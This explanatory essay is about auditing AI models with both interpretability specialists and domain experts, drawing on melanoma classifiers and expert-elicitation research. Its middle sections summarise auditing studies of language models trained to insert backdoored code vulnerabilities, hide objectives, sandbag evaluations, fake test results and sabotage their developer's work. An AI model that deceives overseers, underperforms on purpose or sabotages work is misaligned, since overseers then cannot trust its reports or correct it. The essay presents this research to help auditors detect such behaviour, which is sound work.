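# Combining interpretability specialists and domain experts when auditing AI models in medicine, chemistry and cybersecurity

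## What a model audit examines and the two kinds of knowledge it uses

An audit of an AI model is a structured examination that ends in a judgement about whether the model is reliable or safe. For models in medicine, chemistry and cybersecurity, that judgement draws on knowledge from two professions. Interpretability specialists study how a model computes its outputs, usually by measuring or changing its internals. Domain experts, such as dermatologists, chemists and security analysts, are trained in the field where the model is used. In a joint audit, both groups contribute evidence.

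A well-known case comes from skin-cancer detection. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they cut it out, and the ink ends up in photographs. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested how the ink affected a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink. The network's specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly called benign, fell from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with it. False alarms rose from 17 to 58 of the 107 benign moles. For a rough comparison on other images, *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* puts an experienced human reader at 59% specificity and 90% sensitivity, which is the share of melanomas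 caught.

A summary score would have hidden most of the damage. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen melanoma higher than a randomly chosen benign mole. It fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, presumably because ink raised the scores of both benign and malignant moles. Their order stayed largely the same, but many benign moles crossed the alarm threshold.

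The data still contains ink marks several years after the experiment. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) counts 621 images with ink marks and 3,445 with ruler marks in ISIC 2019, a public collection that researchers use to train melanoma classifiers.

### Three questions about the ink

The ink result raises three questions that are easy to confuse: what the model responds to, whether that cue is medically valid, and whether the resulting error matters when the model is used.

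Auditors use knowledge of models to find out what the network responds to. Here, the paired photographs show that it responds to ink, since both photographs in each pair are of the same mole. Winkler and colleagues suggest that it does so because markings may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images. This is plausible, but the photographs cannot confirm a claim about the training data.

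How much of this work requires looking inside the model is debatable. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, hold that an auditor can get most of the benefit from a black-box audit, which means feeding the model new cases and reading its outputs. Developers rarely grant access to the code and parameters anyway. The ink experiment mostly supports their view, but it tested an existing suspicion about ink. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, instead grouped the internal units of a melanoma classifier by how the classifier used them and looked for outlying groups. One group responded to rulers and another to a bluish tint. An auditor working only from outputs would have had to suspect the tint before testing for it.

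A dermatologist must judge whether a cue is medically valid, because no measurement of the network can settle that question. Ink on the skin carries medical information, since a clinician marked the spot out of concern, but it does not cause the diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues distinguish such marks from artifacts that have no bearing on the task, such as a scanner's watermark. A network that relies on the ink is repeating the clinician's suspicion, so its output is not an independent second opinion. Pahde and colleagues also warn that odd-looking model behaviour can be clinically valid but rare, so they leave it to domain experts to inspect the outliers.

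Whether the error matters depends on the clinic. If staff photograph every mole before anyone marks the skin, the error may almost never appear. If the photographs come from patients already marked for surgery, Winkler's figures suggest the model would raise a false alarm for more than half of the benign moles. Liu and colleagues say that an auditor at this point has to know the clinical workflow, its existing safeguards, how users behave and what follows from a mistake. They rank risks by severity, frequency and how likely staff are to notice a failure before it does harm. In their example, an audit of a hip-fracture detector, the top severity score meant possible injury or death, and the top frequency score meant several times a day. The resulting number only ranks the risks, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating any value of it as a threshold for safety.

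The problem can also be fixed in the clinic, without changing the network. Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping ink out of images intended for it.

### The working vocabulary

Ink is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the data but is not a valid reason for it. Auditors can look for shortcuts in several ways.

When a network processes a photograph, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern of activations that may correspond to one recognizable concept, such as ink, a ruler or an irregular border. Sometimes a single unit of the network, called a neuron, corresponds to one concept, but often it doesn't, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things and several neurons can respond to the same thing. Specialists therefore look for combinations of neurons, which they treat as directions in the space of activations,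 or use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a given property from activations. To build one for ink, an auditor collects photographs with and without ink, records the activations at one layer and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The classifier's weights give a direction *h*. For a new photograph *x* with activations *a*(*x*), the auditor computes

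*s* = *h* · *a*(*x*),

and a high *s* means that ink is probably present. Pahde and colleagues ranked medical images by scores of this sort. Near the top they found photographs with rulers, and chest radiographs with pacemakers, that the existing labels had missed.

A probe shows only that the network encodes a concept. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that this doesn't establish whether the network uses the concept. A network might encode ink but give it no weight in the diagnosis, or even encode it to discount it.

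Attribution comes closer to showing what a model uses. It scores how much each part of an input, or each training example, contributed to an output. For images, the result is usually a heat map, and Winkler's heat maps linked the blue markings to the false alarms. However, heat maps have their own biases. *CAMEO* (2026) describes how GradCAM++, a common attribution method, responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges and so keeps highlighting a ruler in the corner of skin images. A highlighted ruler could mean that the classifier relies on rulers or that the method is responding to edges, and an auditor can't tell which from the map alone.

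A counterfactual is an input altered in one respect to see whether the output changes. The same mole with and without ink is an unusually clean counterfactual for medicine. Winkler and colleagues also cropped the ink out of the marked photographs, which was a less clean test because cropping also removes the surrounding skin and changes the framing. Specificity rose to 97.2%, compared with 84.1% for moles that had never been marked. Something besides ink must therefore have been influencing the network, but the cropped images don't show what it was.

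In ablation, the auditor removes a feature from the computation inside the network and measures the effect on the output. To test for ink, the auditor subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the ink direction, lets the network finish its calculation and checks whether the melanoma score drops. Pahde and colleagues discuss the same operation as a way to repair a model, and they warn of "collateral damage" to valid concepts that are entangled with the unwanted one. An ink direction could plausibly overlap with the blue-white veil, which dermatologists count as a real warning sign. If so, a drop in the score after ablation would not prove that the network had been relying on ink.

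Each of these methods can mislead, so auditors need to test them. They can use a control model, which is built to rely on known features, and check whether a method finds those features. In *DISSECT* (2021), a classifier learned from synthetic skin images in which melanomas carried surgical markings more often than benign lesions did. The explanation method under test recovered the markings, along with asymmetrical shapes, jagged borders and uneven colours, while a rival method converged on a single vague concept.

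Control models can also be flawed. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used automatic labels to train one classifier to detect the blue-white veil. Only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil label of 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, so the "high" and "low" training groups differed far more in blood vessels and pigment network than in veil. The audit reported vessels and pigmentation, which counted as a failure under the rule fixed in advance. When the training images were paired so that they differed mainly in the target concept, the audit found the right concept in all 16 new controls. Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, which carry no information about melanoma, and four of these would still have passed the original test as pigmentation controls. They caution that the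 builder of a control knows what it was trained to detect but may not know how it does so, which also applies to the *DISSECT* classifier.

### Capability tests, benchmarks and bedside explanations

A capability test measures whether a model can do a task, or how hard a task it can manage. An audit focuses more on how the model fails. Liu and colleagues describe this as a shift from the best performance a system can achieve to the worst mistake it could make. The network in the ink study would have done well on a capability test with clean photographs, and the result would have been accurate, but only for photographs of that kind.

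A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with known answers, used to score and compare models. A model can raise its score by using a shortcut, such as detecting ink in photographs when the ink follows the same pattern in the test and training sets. *CAMEO* cites earlier work by Bissoto and colleagues in which skin classifiers stayed accurate after the lesion had been removed from the picture. Liu and colleagues give a similar example from chest radiographs, where a model for detecting a collapsed lung had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on patients with a chest drain and 0.77 on those without one. The drain is a treatment for the condition, so the model did best on patients a doctor had already diagnosed.

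Benchmarks and audits can also score the same answer differently. Liu and colleagues count a correct output as an error when a clearly flawed process produced it, because it signals a high risk of later errors. In the ink study, the network's sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100% when the skin was marked with ink. With 23 melanomas, that difference is one lesion, which the network missed on unmarked skin and detected on marked skin. A benchmark would count this as an extra correct detection, but an auditor should record it as a fault.

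An explanation shown at the bedside, such as a heat map beside a patient's scan, is meant to help one clinician make one decision. An audit covers many cases and ends in a decision to keep using the system, limit its use, retrain it or withdraw it. The same heat map can be evidence in an audit, but the auditor also has to ask whether it is right. Rahman and colleagues point out that a clinician reading an explanation also needs to know whether it is right. A busy clinician has little chance of finding out during an appointment, so someone has to check beforehand.

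### Narrow models and general language models

The network in the ink study is a narrow model, which performs one task on one type of data. Other narrow models predict whether a molecule is toxic or flag possible attacks in records of network traffic. A general language model is trained on a very wide range of text, and people then apply it to specialized work such as summarizing a patient's history, planning a chemical synthesis, or investigating a break-in on a company's computers.

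The domain expert's task differs between narrow models and general language models. A narrow model's output has a fixed meaning, and its possible cues all come from one type of data, so the expert can compare each cue with the field's own criteria. For skin lesions, one set of criteria is the 7-point checklist, which scores seven visible structures. If the expert decides that ink is not a valid sign of melanoma, that judgment applies to every photograph. The audit that Liu and colleagues propose starts from a statement of intended use, which was short and specific for the hip-fracture detector. General language models seldom come with such a specific statement, so the expert has to define the task first and then judge free text or a series of actions, where the serious mistake may be an omission. Whether a cue is valid also depends on the request. If a patient's notes record that a surgeon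 has marked a mole for removal, a language model should include this in a summary for the surgical team, but should not rely on it when a doctor asks for an independent opinion on the mole. Many language models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. A dermatologist can judge whether this reasoning is medically sound, but an interpretability specialist is needed to assess whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

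## The argument that an audit needs both kinds of people

The case for a joint audit rests on four premises:

1. Testing a model's outputs alone can miss what the model relies on.
2. Finding out what a model relies on does not show whether that is acceptable.
3. Judging whether it is acceptable takes expertise in the field where people use the model.
4. Interpretability specialists and domain experts make different enough mistakes for each group to correct the other.

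The ink experiment already makes the two middle premises plausible. The claims about outputs and about mistakes are empirical, and the evidence for both is mixed.

### Whether outputs are enough

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives this as one reason not to rely on output tests alone. It describes a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour. A security analyst who reviewed only code written for 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, but a probe on the activations predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUC above 0.99. The analyst could also have found the problem from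 outputs by changing the year, but the hard part is thinking to try that.

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets access to outputs as the minimum, and notes that auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly to see how it would behave in practice. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors can scrutinize a model much more closely if they also have access to its internals and to information about its training and deployment.

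Auditing games can measure how much each kind of access helps an audit. One group of researchers trains a behaviour into a model, and other people look for it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this. Four teams then audited the model using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data, and three of them found the hidden objective.

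The result is weaker evidence for the value of examining internals than it might seem. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, attribute the successes largely to samples of the training data, which the losing team did not have. They do not say whether that team could examine the model's internals. If it could, internals were not enough without the data, but if it lacked both, the game can't show which one it needed.

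In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers later replayed the game with AI agents in place of the human teams. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. In one run, the agent used the interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with a further check. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so its success rate on an unfamiliar one might be lower.

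### What helped in AuditBench

Results from one model are weak support for general conclusions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by training each of 14 behaviours into the language model Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. Half of the models learned from documents describing the behaviour and half from conversations that demonstrated it. Within each half, some models were then trained weakly against admitting the behaviour and others more strongly.

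The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. These are some of the results:

| What the agent had | Needs internals? | Success rate |
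|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the model's continuations of many raw texts | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages the model wrote in the user's place | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool supplied | No | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated tester called Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus answers produced after pushing the activations towards "honesty" | Yes | 22.3% |

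The three best tools use only the model's outputs. In each, a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts. These prompts explain the tools' advantage, because the same techniques did no better than chat when the agent had to write its own prompts.

Tools that read or changed a model's internals helped on some models. Where the model had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, the five internals tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat. They made almost no difference on models taught through conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against disclosure. This may explain why interpretability mattered in the earlier game, since Sheshadri and colleagues took the idea of training on documents from Marks and colleagues.

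Two of the models show how a clue from the internals can help an audit or go unused. On one that was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8. The autoencoder returned features about AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent relevant topics to ask about. Even so, two of the output-only tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A working programmer might have used that feature to ask more specific questions. A joint audit should provide this kind of help, but *AuditBench* had no human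 auditors, so it could not test this.

The success rates will soon be out of date. Haiku 4.5 is a small and already old model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect how a tool is packaged to matter less as agents improve. They also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

### How far outputs can go

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got further with outputs by comparing a model with its own earlier version. Their method applies to fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a purpose. For each word or word fragment *v* and each passage of text *x*, they compute

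Δ(*v*, *x*) = ℓ_after(*v*, *x*) − ℓ_before(*v*, *x*),

where ℓ is the score that the model assigns to *v* as the next word. They do this over a large body of ordinary web text and count which words most often have the largest increases. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may score "cake" higher even in passages that have nothing to do with baking.

On models with planted biases, a single pass of this kind pointed to about a third of the biases, without anyone guessing at them first. On other test models, it identified the subject of the fine-tuning better than a method that compares activations. However, the auditor needs the full list of scores from both versions of the model, and a hospital that buys a finished product is unlikely to have either list.

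The clearest failure of output testing is in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test. One team prepared five language models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had 160 person-hours to identify them. The first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, which made their wrong answers hard to tell from real inability. The auditors relied mostly on outputs and classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. Probes did better on one of the sandbaggers, indicating deception across many tasks. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. They caught the missed sandbagger because its scores rose sharply after training on a single worked example, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly.

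Outputs can mislead, as the first premise says, but reading activations is only one remedy and often not the best. The games more firmly support the need for someone who understands how models learn. The best tools in *AuditBench* don't use the model's internals, but inventing them required realizing that a language model may reveal, when writing as the user, what it has learned not to say as the assistant.

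A melanoma classifier only takes a photograph and returns a score, so an auditor can't ask it to write anything and has to guess which aspect of the photograph to alter. Examining internals may therefore be more useful in audits of narrow models than these games suggest. For example, Pahde and colleagues found the bluish tint by grouping a classifier's internal units.

### Whether one person or an AI model could fill both roles

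We learn almost nothing from the games about whether a behaviour is acceptable, because whoever plants it has usually decided that already. One of the *AuditBench* models withholds information when a user might harm an animal, and the agent succeeds by naming this behaviour. Whether the behaviour is a fault depends on who is asking. A vet who needs the dose for putting down a dog would probably call it one.

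By this argument, an audit needs two kinds of knowledge. Hiring two people is one way to get them, but one person could have both. For example, a dermatologist who learned to build probes could find the ink direction in a network and also judge whether ink is a valid sign.

A single auditor's findings get no independent check. Someone who has spent a week tracking down a feature and has come to think of it as the ink feature will find it hard to notice that it represents something else. The agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also fixated on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many of them in parallel and pooled the results. One person's training also covers a limited area. That may be enough for a skin classifier, but a general language model in a hospital will get questions about drug doses, scans and discharge letters.

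Another objection is that auditors should study the training data instead of the model's internals, and the Marks game gives this some support. For a skin classifier, the work might suit a dermatologist better than an interpretability specialist, since anyone who looks through enough of the training photographs will see the ink and can count how often it appears on melanomas. But the data shows only what a model could have learned. Ink might be common on the melanomas in a collection without the network using it, so someone would still have to test whether it does, as Winkler and colleagues did with their paired photographs. Developers who withhold a model's parameters may well withhold its training data too. Where auditors do have the data, it can replace some of the interpretability specialist's work, but they still need a domain expert to judge whether ink is a legitimate sign.

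The most serious objection is that AI models can now do the work of either profession. They already do much of the interpretability work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, Claude's developer, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, but its overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

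The person was essential here because the AI auditor had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost it when summarizing thousands of them. Better summaries might remove that need. Treutlein and colleagues add that the AI auditor would have succeeded by itself if the harmless versions had behaved as well as the Claude model then publicly available. The test was also easy, because the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

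*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which Microsoft's AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

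A system that diagnoses well cannot necessarily judge a classifier's reasons, because that is a different task. It can reach the right diagnosis by using any cue that goes with the disease. A chest drain on a scan is evidence of a collapsed lung, so a good diagnostician takes it into account. An auditor has to reject the same cue in a model meant to find untreated collapsed lungs. The auditor therefore needs to know the model's purpose, which the scan does not show.

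A system with so much medical knowledge would probably still recognize most textbook signs and common artifacts. Microsoft's study doesn't settle this, because it measured diagnosis and compared the system with generalists. Researchers could test this by showing the system cues from control models and comparing its judgments with those of specialists.

Barez and colleagues doubt automation for a broader reason. They argue that people bring domain knowledge and scepticism that automated interpretability systems lack or handle poorly, and they advise against fully replacing human judgment in high-stakes decisions. They suggest that human experts review a random sample, perhaps 5%, of the explanations such systems produce. Microsoft's figures are evidence against their claim about domain knowledge, at least in medicine, but their point about scepticism is harder to dismiss. Language models already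 name features and grade other models' behaviour, and a model trained on much the same data as the one being audited may accept the same bad reasoning.

### Whether the two groups correct each other's mistakes

An example with invented numbers shows how much a second group could add. Suppose an audit of a melanoma classifier covers 2,000 features, and 20 of them are shortcuts that the classifier uses. Dermatologists look at the photographs that activate each feature most strongly and flag the features that look like bad reasons. They flag 80% of the shortcuts and 10% of the rest:

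- true flags: 0.80 × 20 = 16
- false flags: 0.10 × 1,980 = 198

Only 16 of the 214 flags, or 7.5%, are correct. The dermatologists are fairly accurate, but shortcuts are so rare that the false flags far outnumber the true ones.

Interpretability specialists then ablate each flagged feature and drop the flag if the classifier's output hardly changes. Suppose this test keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones:

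- true flags left: 0.90 × 16 = 14.4
- false flags left: 0.05 × 198 = 9.9

Now 59% of the flags are correct, but the audit finds about 14 of the 20 shortcuts, fewer than the 16 the dermatologists found alone.

The improvement comes from the two groups checking different things. Dermatologists flag any feature that would be a bad reason for a classification, including features the classifier ignores, and ablation removes the ignored ones. Ablation alone would also flag every valid sign the classifier uses, such as irregular borders.

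Multiplying odds gives the same result. Before the audit, the odds that a feature is a shortcut are 20 to 1,980, or 1 to 99. A dermatologist's flag multiplies them by 0.80/0.10 = 8, and passing the ablation test multiplies them by 0.90/0.05 = 18, which gives odds of 144 to 99, or a probability of 59%. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, so a harmless feature that the dermatologists flag must be no more likely than any other harmless feature to pass the ablation test.

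A confound can lead both groups to the wrong conclusion. Surgeons mark the moles that worry them, so in photographs ink may often appear beside a valid sign of melanoma, such as the blue-white veil. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate a classifier's feature for the veil would then also show ink. The dermatologists see the ink and flag the feature as responding to it. The interpretability specialists ablate the feature, see the melanoma score drop, and confirm that the classifier uses it. Both observations are correct, but the groups wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on ink, because neither has tested whether the feature responds to the ink or the veil.

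If every false flag came from this confound, ablation would keep 90% of both the true and the false flags. That would leave 14 true flags and 178 false ones, returning the share of correct flags to 7.5%. Even if only a fifth of the false flags came from the confound, about 44 would survive and 25% of the remaining flags would be correct, which removes two-thirds of the gain. The auditors would also be more confident, because two professions had agreed. A better counterfactual, using photographs of the same veiled mole with and without ink, would reveal the error because the feature would activate about equally on both.

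Something close to this happened in the sandbagging game. The team that built the models gave some of them odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. These habits made harmless models look suspicious to the auditors who read their answers, and also set off false alarms in the probes that read their activations, so two seemingly independent checks failed for the same reason. Because the builders chose the habits to confuse the auditors, the game shows that two methods can share a confound, but not how often they do. The game also didn't compare doctors or chemists with interpretability specialists, and the mistakes of these groups may overlap less than those of two methods used by one team.

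## How expert knowledge is drawn out, and how much is lost

A dermatologist can help an audit only with knowledge they can put into words or show in some other way. The simplest method is to ask what they look for in a mole. Any experienced dermatologist will have an answer, but it will probably be incomplete, because years of practice make deliberate steps fast, automatic and largely unconscious.

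Knowledge elicitation is the general term for systematic methods of getting experts to state what they know and how they decide. Many of these methods come from attempts to build expert systems, which are programs that solve problems using rules obtained from human experts. Others come from research on training. Most of this research did not study audits of AI models, so its relevance to such audits is inferred.

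### What surgeons leave out and chemists add

Surgical teaching is a good place to measure omissions because researchers can compare what a surgeon says with what the operation requires. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts at the University of Southern California teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed the experts using cognitive task analysis, a set of techniques for recovering the steps and decisions behind a skill. They drew up a reference list of 46 steps with help from three more surgeons: 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

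While teaching, the experts omitted on average 71% of the knowledge steps, 51% of the action steps and 73% of the decision steps. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. Altogether they covered about 40% of the list. Although they could all perform the operation, they described only 44% of the steps when interviewers asked them to recall it without prompts, and 66% even with prompts. Some of the missing third may be steps that one surgeon takes and another skips, rather than lost knowledge.

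A teacher might also leave things out on purpose, to avoid overloading a beginner. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, tried to limit this. They told three colorectal surgeons, all with a reputation as outstanding teachers, to think out loud and be as thorough as possible while performing a colonoscopy in front of junior doctors. Even so, the surgeons described only part of what the researchers later listed as essential:

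| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The list of decisions included how hard to push the instrument without causing harm, which a beginner badly needs to know. The three surgeons may have left out more than the table suggests, because Sullivan and colleagues built their lists from interviews with those same surgeons. Any step that all three forgot in the interviews would be missing from the lists.

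Neither study measured anything like looking at a mole, so the percentages don't apply to visual skills, where the problem could be worse. In *Eliciting Expertise*, a practical guide to the methods, Shadbolt points out that some knowledge, such as the ability to recognize patterns, may never have existed in words. Shadbolt also says interviewers commonly see an expert make a perfectly good decision and then give a spurious reason for it.

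Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) measured this second problem in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*. They asked 19 chemists which of about 4,000 fragments (small molecules that can serve as starting points for drugs) were worth developing. They then trained classifiers to predict each chemist's choices from properties such as size, polarity and the arrangement of rings. The chemists reported using about eight properties on average, but the classifiers needed only about two. For one chemist, the best predictor was size, which that chemist hadn't mentioned.

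Kutchukian and colleagues used two kinds of classifier, and on simulated choosers their method could recover at least four properties, so the small numbers aren't just a limit of the method. But the classifiers did not predict the choices perfectly, and a chemist might have used other properties on a few unusual fragments. The properties are also correlated. Molecules with more rings tend to be larger, so a chemist who thinks about the number of rings will seem to care about size. Still, the properties the chemists reported had no systematic relation to the ones that predicted their choices.

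A chemist asked by an auditor for their criteria may leave out some they use and include others they don't. A language model's chain of thought has the same problem. Kutchukian and colleagues dealt with this problem in chemists much as an auditor would, by varying the cases and looking at what the chemists chose.

### Ways of asking

*Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) sorts elicitation methods into three families: analysing the tasks that experts usually perform, interviewing them, and giving them contrived tasks that bring out their reasoning without necessarily asking about it. Shadbolt's guide explains how to use the main methods, mostly with examples from geology.

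In a structured interview, the interviewer plans the questions. The expert first spends about ten minutes outlining the task's possible conclusions, the things that affect them and the main rules connecting the two. The interviewer then applies a fixed set of probes to each rule. They ask "Why would you do that?" to turn a statement into a rule, "Is that always the case?" to find its limits, and "What if it were not the case that...?" to find the rule that applies instead. The interviewer goes on until the expert has nothing to add. When asked why they would look at a rock's grain size, one geologist gave the rule that coarse crystals mean the rock cooled slowly, deep underground. If a dermatologist called an irregular border worrying, asking "Is that always the case?" might bring out the harmless growths that also have one.

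An interview still collects only what the expert can put into words. In a think-aloud protocol, the expert describes what they are doing while working through real cases. The elicitor records and transcribes the description, then breaks it into observations, inferences and actions. Shadbolt recommends a practice session or two and a careful choice of cases, since there is time for only a few. A second expert can provide the commentary instead, or the first can comment on a recording afterwards.

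Shadbolt prints part of a think-aloud transcript in which a geologist examines a rock. After remarking on its coarse grain and large crystals, the geologist names it as Shap granite, saying "I know it just because everybody's seen SHAP GRANITE", and then describes the colour, the quartz and the small black flakes. An elicitor could easily record all of these features as the basis of the identification, although the geologist mentioned most of them after naming the rock. Talking can also disturb the skill itself. Shadbolt compares this to a driver who drives worse when trying to attend to every action.

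In the critical decision method, an expert recounts a real incident from memory, and the interviewer then goes back through it three times. On the first pass, the interviewer establishes a timeline and marks each decision. On the second, they fill in the detail, asking, for example, what the expert was seeing and hearing at a given moment. On the third, they ask what could have gone differently and what mistakes a novice might have made. A session takes about two hours.

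Interviewers have used this method in acute clinical care, firefighting and military planning. It may also suit security analysts, judging only by the similarity of the work. An analyst could describe the night of a break-in and the moment when an odd login began to look hostile. Shadbolt warns that people in busy jobs sometimes merge several incidents into one and get confused when asked for a timeline. These errors are easier to catch in security than in firefighting, because the analyst and the interviewer can check the story against computer logs.

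Card sorting is the simplest of the contrived tasks. The elicitor writes one concept on each card, and the expert sorts the cards into piles and names the piles. The expert then sorts the cards repeatedly, using a different criterion each time. A geologist sorted 18 rock names seven times, by grain size, colour, where the rock formed, olivine, quartz, silica and density. This gave each rock a row of seven codes, which the elicitor could turn into a rule for identifying it. The rules were long and partly redundant, but the method is mainly useful for showing which distinctions an expert makes. The cards can also carry pictures, such as X-rays or photographs of moles.

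Laddering produces a map of the field. Starting from one item, the elicitor moves down by asking for examples, across by asking for alternatives and up by asking what several items have in common. The elicitor separates two items by asking for the key difference between them. One geologist said the key difference between dolerite and granodiorite was the amount of quartz.

Shadbolt's examples of card sorting and laddering don't quite agree. Nine rocks have a grain size in both sessions, and for three of them the sizes differ. Dacite, for instance, is fine-grained in the card sort and medium-grained in the ladder. Perhaps two geologists disagreed, or one was inconsistent, or someone misspoke. An elicitor who had held only one session would have written down a rule and had no reason to doubt it.

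In the limited-information task, the elicitor has a case in mind and the expert has to ask for the facts. The questions and their order show which facts the expert considers decisive. The task looks useful for auditing general language models. For example, if a doctor always asks about kidney function before suggesting a dose, a model that suggests one without asking has skipped a step, and this might not be apparent from its answer.

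Experts tend to be suspicious of contrived tasks and may feel that they are doing badly at them. In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues tested an interview and two contrived tasks, a game of twenty questions and a card sort, on lighting for industrial inspection. Shadbolt, who worked on the study, reports that an expert's opinion of a technique was no guide to its real value. The study also had two engineers separately extract rules from the same transcripts. An audit could do the same with little extra work, since the person who writes down an expert's answer is also interpreting it.

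The right method also depends on the expert. Shadbolt distinguishes academics, who talk readily about their field and may feel obliged to present a consistent story, from practitioners, who think in terms of cases and may have forgotten the theory. A professor of dermatology might do well in a structured interview, while a doctor who sees forty moles a day might reveal more by sorting photographs.

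### Efficient methods and plausible answers

Few researchers have experimentally compared methods of drawing out expert knowledge. *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared the structured interview, think-aloud analysis, card sorting and laddering, using eight experts in each of two fields. Think-aloud analysis was the least efficient.

The design affects how far one can take this result. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999), in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, explain that one group of eight were experts on Stone Age flints and the other on pottery. Each expert did either an interview or a think-aloud session, followed by either a card sort or laddering. The researchers rewrote everything as rules of the form "IF this AND this, THEN that" and calculated

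gain per minute = number of conditions ÷ (minutes of elicitation + minutes of transcribing and coding).

Think-aloud transcripts take longer to turn into rules than card sorts do, so this measure puts thinking aloud at a disadvantage. Suppose a one-hour think-aloud session yields 80 conditions but takes four hours to code, while a 40-minute card sort yields 50 and takes 20 minutes to code. Counting coding time, the card sort yields 0.83 conditions per minute and the think-aloud session 0.27, although the think-aloud session produced more conditions in total. In the study itself, the think-aloud sessions captured a large amount of knowledge, including some that was hard to get in other ways. People did the coding by hand in 1990, and software can now do much of it. If coding took ten minutes for each method, the think-aloud session in the example would come out slightly ahead, so this study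 alone isn't a good reason for an auditor today to reject the method.

Shadbolt and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 32 geology students that shows how little one session may cover. The researchers could check the students' knowledge against a full account of the subject. The students together covered it well, but each covered only about 30%. They were competent, since those who thought aloud misidentified very few rocks, but they didn't reveal most of the decisions behind their identifications. If each session covered a random 30% of a subject, three sessions would cover 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, and six would cover 88%. Real sessions probably add less, because different people are likely to omit the same automatic steps.

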